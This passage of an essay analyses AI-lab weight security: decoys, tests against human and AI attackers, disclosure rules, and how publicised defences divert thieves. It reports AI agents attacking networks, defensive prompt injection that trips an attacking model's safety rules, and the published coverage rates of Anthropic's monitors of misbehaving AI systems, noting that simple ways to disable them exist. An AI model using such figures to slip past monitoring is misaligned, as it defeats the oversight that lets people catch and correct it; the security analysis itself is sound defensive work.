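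Such a limit still slows a thief who has read about it, but a lab that published its monitoring rules would teach intruders how to avoid setting off an alarm.

### Decoys and fake weights

Anthropic's 2024 list includes "honeypots (including fake model weights)" to detect unauthorised access. These are the closest match to LoJack among a lab's defences, because the company announced that it planned to use decoys but didn't disclose where they would be. It also called its descriptions non-binding, so an attacker can't be certain that the fake weights exist.

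A decoy works because nobody has an honest reason to use it. If someone opens a fake weights file or logs in with a planted password, the lab can be fairly sure it has an intruder, and it knows which part of the network the intruder has reached. An alarm triggered by unusual behaviour is harder to interpret, because an engineer working late might also set it off. Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, recommends simple decoys as a cheap early warning that almost any organisation can install.

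Decoys also make exploring risky for an intruder. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, point out that attackers often get into a network unnoticed and study it while its defenders know little about them. If some machines and files are fake, the intruder may give himself away by looking around. Fake weights could also waste his time. If a limit on outgoing data makes copying them take days, he may not discover that they are worthless until he has finished and tried to run them.

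News of one lab's decoys could affect intruders at another lab that has none. An attacker who reads about Anthropic's fake weights may reasonably wonder whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind have some too, since RAND includes decoys in its SL3 measures and the leading labs are probably around that level. He might even decide that no lab is worth attacking. If he does break into a lab without decoys, he might reject a genuine file as too good to be true, or spend days checking it. That lab would then lose less without having paid for decoys.

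### Experiments with professional testers

Ferguson-Walter, who studies deception for the US government, began with a team of three professional testers, who are paid to attack organisations' networks and find weak points. The team attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart.

The first time, the testers did not know about the decoys, which made up 19% of the machines but received 83% of the attacks. When attacks failed, the testers blamed their typing or their tools. The next time, the researchers told them about the decoys. The testers became more cautious and chose different machines, but they got no better at telling which were fake.

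The third attack is the closest anyone has come to testing whether claims of decoys protect a network that has none. The researchers told the testers there were decoys when there weren't any. The testers spent a lot of time hunting for them, confidently labelled real machines as fake, and never realised that every machine was genuine. Before the fourth attack, the testers read the decoy system's user guide. They then avoided setting off alerts, but had to use slower methods to do so.

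This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one team with no comparison group, and by the third attack the testers knew that real decoys had already fooled them. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed a much larger experiment, the Tularosa Study, in which 139 professional testers each spent a day alone attacking an identical copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For about half of them, the researchers added 50 decoys that looked real in a scan but that nobody could break into. They also told about half of the testers, including some with decoys and some without, "There may be deception on the network." The researchers assigned testers to groups at random, and the analysis covered the 123 who remained after exclusions for reasons such as a late start.

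| Group | Testers | Average number of successful attacks reported | Average number of alerts from the most common attack on real machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| No decoys, false warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Decoys hindered the testers. Part of the delay came from having twice as many machines to examine, but that is also how decoys work in practice. In more than half of the commands that named a machine, that machine was a decoy. Every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine, so a defender watching the alerts could have responded in time.

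If anything, the decoys worked better when testers were told that there might be deception. Informed testers aimed one widely used attack tool at 3.4 decoys on average, compared with 1.7 for the others, and set off their first decoy alert after about 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think that the informed testers went looking for the deception. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

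The warning may have made testers more careful about logging in to decoys. Only 11 warned testers tried to, compared with 22 who weren't warned. But *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, a dissertation that reanalysed the study's network traffic, concludes that decoys work significantly better when attackers know about them, and that the effect seems to last.

Testers who received the false warning reported 43% fewer successes than those who faced neither decoys nor a warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of them blamed their failures on traps that did not exist. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that their simulated network was too tidy, and that an attacker on a real one would find plenty of oddities to mistake for traps. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

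There is therefore little direct evidence that one lab's decoys protect a lab that has none. The evidence comes from three testers whom the researchers misled about the network they were attacking. A spy inside a rival lab would know only that another company had once planned to use decoys, which is a much weaker warning than the testers received.

These experiments also could not measure deterrence, because the testers had accepted a paid job and could not choose another network or leave. Ferguson-Walter notes that nobody was defending the network and that the testers faced no repercussions. People who risked prison might have avoided anything suspicious instead of hunting for it. The experiments do show that decoys reduce what an intruder achieves once inside. *The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, found the same in a separate controlled experiment, where deception on individual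 computers prevented testers from completing a data theft. According to Ferguson-Walter, those testers spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as to real machines.

### Decoys against AI attackers

All of those testers were human, but AI agents can now carry out attacks by themselves. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* that criminals and spies were using ARTEX, a free program that coordinates several AI agents in an attack, within weeks of its release in July 2026.

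Roh and colleagues tested decoys against ARTEX and the model Claude Opus 4.8. Before each attack, an AI model read a web application's code and planned fake pages and passwords for it, which typically cost about $2 per application. When a visitor behaved like an attacker, for example by using one of the fakes, the system silently moved them to an isolated copy of the application. Claude broke into 26 of 40 real applications without this defence and 5 with it. ARTEX's successes on the 40 applications fell from 20 to none, although nine of its runs against the defence gave no valid result. On 20 new applications, ARTEX's successes fell from 15 to none.

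Much of the protection came from redirecting the attacker to the copy. In about half of the runs with decoys, ARTEX's attack succeeded, but only against the copy. The attackers were fooled even though their instructions had told them to be suspicious of convenient shortcuts. In 30 of 120 tasks, ARTEX also reported a planted fake secret as genuine, which suggests that an AI attacker might also steal fake weights without realising it.

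Decoys were less effective in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026). One small AI model ignored all of them because it had found a real access key that the system was leaking. In a later test, a different small model stole the protected records in all 20 sessions when the leak was open. It failed in all 20 when the leak was closed, and in all 20 when a decoy key replaced the real one. The decoy key prevented no more thefts than closing the leak did, but it identified the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. Decoys are therefore a poor substitute for ordinary security, and they work best where an intruder has to search.

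Ghifiardi also reports that a legitimate AI agent with a valid key used the decoy key instead and lost its access. If a lab lets AI agents search its systems, it can no longer assume that anyone who touches a decoy is an intruder.

Most other recent results favour decoys. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) used planted passwords, misdirection and traps to protect all 11 of their test machines from AI attackers. Horizon3.ai's *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton that compared 21 AI models with 47 human testers and found that deception still works on AI, though for different reasons than on humans. A defender can also plant text that triggers an attacking model's safety rules and makes it stop. A reader of Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) cites research by the company Tracebit in which this method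 cut the share of attacks that gained administrator control from 57% to 5%. Another reader objects that the method depends on safety rules that attackers know how to bypass.

AI attackers recognise decoys much more often when they know what to look for. In *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), they recognised 19% of decoys without special instructions and 97% when the researchers had told them how to recognise the types in use. The human testers who had read the user guide also learned to avoid alerts. Both results support announcing that decoys exist while keeping their design secret, and give labs a reason not to rely on the same well-known products.

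### What discovery costs a state

Even a decoy that always catches the intruder deters him only if being caught would hurt him. Car thieves feared LoJack partly because it could lead the police to them. A hacker who works for a foreign intelligence service is usually in his own country, protected by the government that employs him. In 2014, the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and a decade later none of them had stood trial.

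Spies who travel take more of a risk. In 2018, Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer seeking aircraft-engine secrets. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022, and he was released in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Xu worked by cultivating employees, and an employee who steals for a foreign state is even easier to arrest because he lives where the lab is. Decoys and secret monitoring should therefore deter insiders more than they deter hackers abroad. Like a car thief, an insider can also go to prison for a single attempt.

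For a remote hacker, the larger consequence of discovery may be lost access. In late 2020, the security company FireEye investigated an unfamiliar device registered to an employee's account and discovered that intruders had hidden a back door in a SolarWinds software update. The US government later identified the intruders as Russian intelligence. About 18,000 customers had received the update, and the intruders had used it to get into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. FireEye's discovery exposed the whole operation.

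Governments can add their own penalties. The United States responded to the SolarWinds operation in April 2021 by expelling ten Russian diplomats and imposing sanctions on Russian technology companies. The hackers kept operating, and in January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the same group had broken into the email of some of its senior executives.

The strongest case for deterrence is the agreement of September 2015, in which China and the United States promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. It followed the charges against the army officers and an American threat of sanctions. FireEye counted far fewer break-ins by Chinese groups afterwards, but the fall had begun more than a year earlier, in mid-2014. American officials later accused China of breaking its promise. Exposure may have contributed to the fall, but several other things also changed in those years.

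#### Why these costs may be too small

As with car theft, an attack on a lab stops being worthwhile when the expected cost of discovery is greater than the expected gain from success. If a state values a model at $1 billion and expects a 50% chance of discovery, discovery has to cost it more than $1 billion to deter it. That threshold falls to $250 million at an 80% chance and about $53 million at 95%. Nobody can put an exact price on a lost zero-day, a wasted year or an expelled diplomat, but a government that badly wants the model may well value them at less than $250 million. A lab can make discovery much more likely than LoJack's rare trackers did, but a model is worth far more than a car, and the attacker does not go to prison.

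AI tools may further reduce what an attacker loses when it is discovered. A state that attacks with a free public program such as ARTEX gives away very little if the lab catches it, because it has not exposed a scarce zero-day. It also needs fewer skilled people for the next attempt.

An attacker who loses little when an attempt fails can keep trying. If a lab catches 80% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes five has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. If the lab catches 95%, the chance is still 23%. In practice the attempts would probably not be independent, because the lab would learn from each one it caught.

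### What detection is worth without deterrence

Hidden detection can still prevent a theft by an attacker it doesn't deter. A thief has to find the weights, get access to them and send out a very large file, and the lab can stop him at any point before he finishes. Suppose the file is 2 terabytes and the lab limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes an hour. The copy would take 200 hours, or more than eight days. If he touches a decoy and the lab shuts him out after one day of copying, he leaves with 12% of the file, which is not enough to run the model.

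Without the limit on outgoing data, the thief might finish before anyone responded to the decoy's alert. The limit also needs the decoy or some other means of detection, because otherwise a patient thief could wait out the eight days. Even with both, the protection depends on the lab responding quickly.

Unlike LoJack, this kind of protection benefits mainly the lab that pays for it. An intruder who has been shut out of one lab and has lost little may try a rival next. The rival benefits only if the first lab shares what it found. After FireEye published what it knew about the SolarWinds back door, thousands of other organisations could search their own networks for the same intruders. If a lab removed an intruder but kept the details to itself, the intruder could still use the same tools on its competitors.

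## What labs reveal about their security, and what the law requires

An attacker can read what a lab has published about its defences before trying to break in. Most leading developers have a safety policy that covers the security of model weights. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 11 such policies in its 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Anthropic publishes its security goals to push its own departments to meet them, to encourage other developers to set similar ones, and to show customers and policymakers where safety practices are heading. Foreign intelligence services can also read what AI companies publish, so each company has to decide what to leave out.

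### Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement

In May 2025, Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic's ASL scale differs from RAND's SL scale. Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls but named only some of them.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives more detail. An employee who wants access to the weights must get a second person's approval, use a physical security key and give a reason, and the access expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved software. Changes to the most sensitive code need extra review, and Claude helps check the routine ones. About 5.2% of employees worked on security or closely related jobs.

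Most of these are standard practices at security-conscious companies, so a skilled attacker would learn little from the list. The attacker might learn more from the fact that Anthropic was still working to reduce the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them, which shows that gaps exist but not where they are.

The standard's goal is for Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state-sponsored hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with comparable resources.

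ASL-3 also doesn't cover "sophisticated insiders", a term that includes any insider, whatever their skill, who has continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic broadened the exclusion to all of these people eight days before the announcement. The previous version of its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so ASL-3 commits Anthropic to less than SL3 would on this point.

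### The dispute over who counts as an insider

In November 2025, a critic outside the company argued that Anthropic was breaking its own policy, whose ASL-3 standard is supposed to protect against corporate spies. Claude runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of its weights are there. The critic argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it, a team of corporate spies could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights. Google has an obvious motive because it develops competing models.

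The critic thought such a theft was unlikely, and gave about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth attempting within a year. The critic objected that Anthropic had promised a level of protection it probably did not have.

A senior member of Anthropic's security team replied that the company applied ASL-3 to all its cloud providers, but could not discuss particular partnerships. Another employee said the standard did not cover the scenario, because people at a cloud company could count as sophisticated insiders. The critic objected that readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that the wider reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard instead of 50 to 100.

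The employee then said the exclusion was meant for people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom worked at Anthropic. The employee wasn't sure why the policy used broader words. On that reading, data-centre staff without that access are among the attackers ASL-3 is supposed to stop. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them.

A defender of the cloud companies pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic answered that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would need to resist physical tampering, which suggested they did not yet have it.

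Outsiders could not settle the question because the evidence was in arrangements that Anthropic would not describe. Anthropic kept the broad wording in its February 2026 risk report. When a lab announces that it has met its own standard, it has written the standard, interpreted it and judged its own performance. Even if the claim is true, it is much less credible than a pass from an independent assessor.

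### What Anthropic publishes now

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company maintains a public roadmap of safety goals and publishes a risk report every three to six months.

The February report lists ten notable security controls. Besides the measures announced in 2025, they include making people with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, and rejecting sensitive requests from unapproved network locations even if the password is right. The list omits decoys, which Anthropic included among its measures in May 2025. An attacker can't tell whether the company has dropped them or stopped disclosing them.

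Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, names the same ten controls. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a review on a security blog, notes that Anthropic redacted caveats about six of them without saying which six. If the caveats describe weaknesses, attackers now know that more than half of the controls have some, but they still have to find them.

The August report also acknowledges that Anthropic can't stop a state that uses new chains of zero-days, and asserts that no other frontier developer can either. It gives several reasons why theft will become harder to prevent. One is a form of diversion, in which stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic makes it harder to copy a model's abilities through distillation or to use the model anonymously.

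Some of the report's disclosures are unusually specific. Anthropic uses AI to check its staff's use of AI, and it published the share of traffic each monitor reads. One monitor reads 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which AI uses tools. The company is mainly looking for misbehaving AI systems, but the same checks might expose an insider who used AI to help with a theft.

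Like LoJack, this hidden defence has a low prevalence, but here the company has published the figure. At the 0.2% rate, a monitor that picks requests at random has an 18% chance of reading at least one of a user's requests if the user makes 100, and about an 86% chance if the user makes 1,000. A request that the monitor reads may still go uncaught, since the whole system passes only about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. Anthropic also admits that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, which it describes only in the private version of the report to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models.

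The report describes a break-in through suppliers. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to several models, including the then-restricted Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic found no sign that they had accessed the weights, and it closed the route the day it learned of the break-in. A thief could learn from this that suppliers have been a weak point, but could no longer exploit them in the same way.

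#### Publishing a timetable

The roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026, gives dates by which Anthropic expects to be better protected, so an attacker who believes them has a reason to act sooner. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for security threats. By July 2027, it aims to have made most of a list of improvements across its systems, including the physical security of its data centres.

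Anthropic is also testing networks cut off from the internet. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier versions of the roadmap, shows that in May 2026 the company doubted such networks would be practical within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, mainly to measure how much they slowed its staff, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done less on the physical security for those environments.

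Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap to protect trade secrets and avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences, but all full-time employees can read the full version. The policy also requires the company to share each unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees. This access lets staff object if the public version is misleading, but a foreign intelligence service could read what the company withheld by recruiting just one of them.

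### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

Other labs publish less about their defences, and what they do publish is hard to compare.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models that reach a "High" level of dangerous capability. It describes general measures such as layered defences, restricted access and independent audits. In June 2025, OpenAI added that it protected weights with limits on access and outgoing data, monitoring, and a programme for insider risk. It did not claim a RAND security level or list the attackers it expected to stop.

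Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale to recommend security levels for the whole field, rather than to report its own security. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommends about SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, about SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The company has also warned that its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether other developers do the same, since one lab's security does little for society if thieves can steal a similar model from another lab.

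xAI, which develops the Grok models, stated in its August 2025 framework that its security was good enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. It gave little detail that would let a reader check this.

| Lab | What it states publicly | Attackers it names | Detail about controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It meets its own ASL-3 standard | Covers most non-state attackers; excludes states that target it and insiders with access to weights systems | Ten controls, with caveats on six redacted |
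| OpenAI | It strengthens security for models with "High" capability | No public list of who is covered or excluded | General types of control |
| Google DeepMind | It recommends RAND levels for particular capabilities | Those that RAND assigns to each level | Few specific controls |
| xAI | It can stop motivated non-state thieves | Non-state attackers | Very little |

An attacker could not use these statements to rank the four labs reliably. Anthropic and xAI make similar claims about non-state attackers, but Anthropic gives far more information to support its own. And a lab that admits to more weaknesses may just be more honest. But none of the four labs claims to be secure against the most capable states.

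### What a security level implies about a model

Anthropic designed ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When a policy ties security to capability this way, announcing a higher security level for a new model also signals that the model is valuable, just as a camera on a house can suggest there is something inside worth stealing.

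Anthropic weakened this signal with Claude Opus 4 by applying ASL-3 when it could no longer rule out that the model was capable enough to need it, before establishing that it was. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models cross a dangerous threshold. If a lab applies its stricter level only to those 10, a thief who sees the announcement knows that the model has crossed it. If the lab also applies the level to 30 models it is unsure about, the chance is only 10 in 40, or 25%. If it applies the level to every model, the thief learns nothing about that model's capability from the announcement.

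Anthropic has moved towards the last of these. By February 2026 it required ASL-3 for both of its newest large models, though not for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its current policy sets no new security level for the next capability thresholds. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but it recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4.

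But the 2026 policy also requires Anthropic to reveal more about its models' capabilities directly. If the company decides that a model it uses internally poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

The August report described an unreleased model called Model 2. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company's staff used it heavily for coding and other work. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, another of the company's strongest models. A state that wants to speed up its own AI research could easily learn from these details which model to steal.

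OpenAI has given similar hints. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities.

These disclosures may attract thieves more than disclosing a security level does, because they make a model look more valuable without making it look harder to steal. Outsiders still have good reason to want this information, because a dangerous model can cause harm even if it never leaves the company.

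### What the law requires labs to publish

Labs used to decide for themselves whether to publish anything about their security. California and the European Union have since set rules, and New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its requirements to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders. Developers choose their own security level and do not have to say which RAND level they meet. Anthropic covers the law's requirements in documents separate from its scaling policy, so the policy is not its full legal disclosure.

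New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and amended it to follow California's law closely. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

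| Rules | What the public sees | What the government receives in confidence | What companies may leave out of the public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework that covers weight security | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Details whose release would harm trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar framework | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Similar details |
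| EU code of practice | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The full framework and reports on each model; serious security breaches within 5 days | Details that would weaken security or reveal commercial secrets |

The EU code comes closest to making labs disclose which attackers they defend against. A company that signs it must set a security goal that specifies the attackers its defences are meant to stop, including outside groups and insiders. The company gives the full version to the EU's AI Office, but can leave anything that would help a thief out of the published summary.

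The laws also differ on when a company must report the theft of model weights. The EU code treats such a theft as a serious security breach that must be reported. Under California's law, a company has to report it as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. A spy agency could copy a model and use it quietly for years without triggering California's requirement, and other labs might never learn that they should look for the same intruder.

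California requires a company that redacts its framework to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the original for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risks or follows its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This makes a false claim about security riskier than it would be in an ordinary press release. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model.

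In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the power to act on those results. In its roadmap, the company promises a further proposal by 15 December on evaluators who would work inside labs with access to confidential information. These evaluators could check a lab's security without publishing the details, but a foreign state could try to recruit any of them.

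### Outside reviews and ratings

An independent reviewer can check both a lab's claims and its reasons for keeping things secret. When Anthropic (2025) published a pilot risk report, it showed METR the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic's current policy requires a full external review only when a report covers models that can largely automate AI research and has redactions that stop outsiders from judging the risk. The reviewer would then publish an opinion on whether the redactions were justified.

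Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times. thezvi points out that it had not done so for the August 2026 report, so nobody outside the company has published a judgement on whether the six hidden caveats are minor exceptions or serious gaps.

Public scorecards reveal little about how well labs protect their model weights. In December 2025, the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. These grades cover many subjects, with no separate mark for protecting weights. AI Lab Watch, an independent website, scored companies in 2025 on their preparation for extreme security, but it had to rely largely on public information, so a company could lose marks for keeping good defences secret.

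The reviews described in the Financial Times in December 2026 come closer to a real security rating, because they used RAND's levels. But they put OpenAI and Anthropic at the same level, so a thief could not use them to choose between the two. A more precise public ranking would help customers and regulators, but it would also help thieves choose a target.

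## When publicising a security level harms rivals

A public ranking of labs' security would most help a thief who could make only one attempt, because he would want to target the weakest lab. A thief who planned to attack every lab would have little use for it. The harm to a weaker lab therefore depends on how many attempts its attackers can make and what they do after a failure.

### One attempt, several attempts or both labs

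The numbers in this example are invented. Labs A and B have equally useful models, and an attack on either has a 50% chance of success. Lab A then improves its security, which cuts an attacker's chance of success there to 20%. Lab A can keep this secret or publicise it, and an attacker who hears about it believes it. The models are so valuable that they are always worth attacking, so this attacker never gives up in advance, unlike the burglar in the two-house example.

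An attacker with time for one attempt picks between labs A and B at random if he can't tell which is more secure. He attacks B half the time and succeeds half the time when he does, so B's risk is 50% × 50% = 25%. If A improves its security in secret, he still picks at random, and B's risk stays at 25%. If A publicises the improvement, he always attacks B, and B's risk doubles to 50%.

A more persistent attacker tries one lab, moves on to the other if he fails, and stops once he has a model. Half the time he starts with B, where he has a 50% chance of success. The other half he starts with A, and B's risk is 25%, because he has a 50% chance of failing at A and then a 50% chance of succeeding at B. B's overall risk is the average of the two, or 37.5%.

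If A hardens its security in secret, an attacker who starts with A fails 80% of the time and goes on to B more often. B's risk from an attacker who starts with A is therefore 80% × 50% = 40%. Its risk from one who starts with B is 50%, so its overall risk is the average, 45%. If A publicises its security, the attacker always starts with B, and B's risk is 50%.

An attacker who wants both models attacks both labs whatever he hears, so B's risk is 50% throughout.

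| Attacker | B's risk before A hardens | B's risk if A hardens in secret | B's risk if A publicises it | Thefts from both labs per 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one attempt | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50 before; 35 if secret; 50 if publicised |
| Tries each lab once, stops after a success | 37.5% | 45% | 50% | 75 before; 60 either way |
| Attacks both regardless | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100 before; 70 either way |

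With the one-attempt attacker, publicity causes all of the harm to B and cancels the fall in total thefts that secret hardening would bring. With the persistent attacker, secret hardening already raises B's risk by 7.5 percentage points, because more attackers fail at A and move on to B. Publicity adds only 5 more points, which it shifts from A. Publicity doesn't change total thefts, because the attacker steals nothing only if he fails at both labs, and the chance of that is 80% × 50% = 40% whichever he tries first.

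If the attacker could keep trying until he succeeded, he would certainly steal one of the models. Suppose he picks a lab at random for each attempt and the labs learn nothing from his failures. Before A hardens, each lab is the victim half the time. After A hardens in secret, each attempt has a 10% chance of stealing A's model and a 25% chance of stealing B's, so B is the victim in 25 of every 35 thefts, or 71%. If A publicises its security, the attacker targets only B until he succeeds, and B's risk is 100%.

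A still has reason to strengthen its security. Against the persistent attacker in the table, secret hardening lowers A's risk from 37.5% to 15%, a drop three times as large as the rise in B's risk.

### When an announcement changes the attacker's choice

Publicising A's security harms B only if B's model is an acceptable substitute for A's. In Mexico, the diverted thefts that researchers could measure were of the cars most similar to the protected ones. An attacker with one attempt multiplies each model's value to him by his chance of stealing it, and chooses the lab with the higher result. With a 20% chance at A and a 50% chance at B, he will still attack A if its model is worth more than two and a half times as much to him as B's.

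If A's model is only somewhat better than B's, an announcement by A can hurt B more than if the two models were equal. Suppose A's model is worth 1.5 times as much to the attacker. While he thinks the labs are equally protected, he always attacks A, so B's risk is zero. Once he learns that A has hardened its security, he expects to gain more from attacking B, and B's risk rises to 50%. An announcement by the leader may therefore hurt the lab with the second-best model most.

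Mikos adds that criminals switch targets more readily when switching takes little time and money. An attacker who switches labs might have to recruit a new insider or study an unfamiliar network. A lab's announcement is therefore likely to have more effect on attackers who have not yet done this work at that lab. A spy service that already has an agent inside A, for example, might carry on despite the announcement.

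The attacker's effort must also be limited, or he would attack both labs. Constantin quotes the chief executive of the intelligence company Strider, who thinks spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Large spy services usually spy on more than one country at once. If they treat labs similarly, one lab's announcement will affect them less than it would affect a group with only one team.

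The thief must also believe lab A's claim that it has hardened its security. When the two labs' models are equally valuable, he will choose lab B if he even slightly suspects that A is harder to rob, because he has no other reason to prefer either lab. When A's model is worth one and a half times as much as B's, he switches to B only if he is more than about 56% sure that A has really hardened its security.

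Finally, the announcement has to contain information that the attacker could not easily have found himself. Suppose he has one attempt and an 80% chance of discovering which lab is weaker through his own research. If A says nothing, B's risk is 80% × 50% plus 20% × 25%, or 45%. An announcement then adds 5 points, instead of the 25 it would add if he had no chance of finding out himself. Some of this research is easy. For instance, Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, which a foreign intelligence service could learn from the news.

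An announcement is therefore most likely to hurt rivals when the attacker could breach at least one lab but has few teams and poor information about the labs, as might be true of a mid-sized state or a very skilled criminal group. It is less likely to hurt them when the attacker is a leading intelligence service that has already investigated every lab, or an amateur who would fail at all of them.

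### How attackers have chosen among labs

Nobody seems to have measured whether attackers move from one AI lab to another when the first improves its security. Known thefts of leading models' weights are too few for a comparison, and there may be others that the labs never noticed.

Even a longer list might not help, because some thieves steal from the lab where they work. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a former Google engineer whom American prosecutors indicted in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Other labs' security levels hardly matter to such an employee, but they could matter to a foreign intelligence service deciding which lab's employees to recruit.

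There is more evidence about distillation, which is copying a model by training another on its answers. If security diverts anyone from one lab to another, it should divert these copiers, because they need only another subscription to try copying a second lab's model.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It reports that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax held over 13 million, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. All three concentrated on Claude's most distinctive abilities, such as writing code, using software tools and working through multi-step tasks.

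Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still copying an older one. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model. This is good evidence that copiers pay close attention to what a model can do and can change targets within a day. But it does not show that defences drive copiers to other labs, because MiniMax moved to a better model from the same company.

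Once blocked, the copiers usually found another way to reach Claude. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it, and one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Some of Anthropic's industry partners had seen the same copiers on their own platforms. The copiers may have gone there after Anthropic blocked them, or they may have been using several services from the start.

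The advisory that NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026 suggests that copiers often used several labs' models from the start. All six companies it names copied Claude and at least one other lab's models. Five copied GPT, three copied Gemini and two copied Grok. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot alone had used 18 American models. The copiers are therefore more like an attacker who targets both labs than one who targets only the easier one.

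China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no factual or legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

The agencies also describe a system that could divert copying from one lab to another. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the companies sent their requests through central software that could reach many models and providers and chose routes partly by price. When a provider blocked one route, the software switched to another. It could presumably switch to another lab's model just as easily if the copier considered the models interchangeable.

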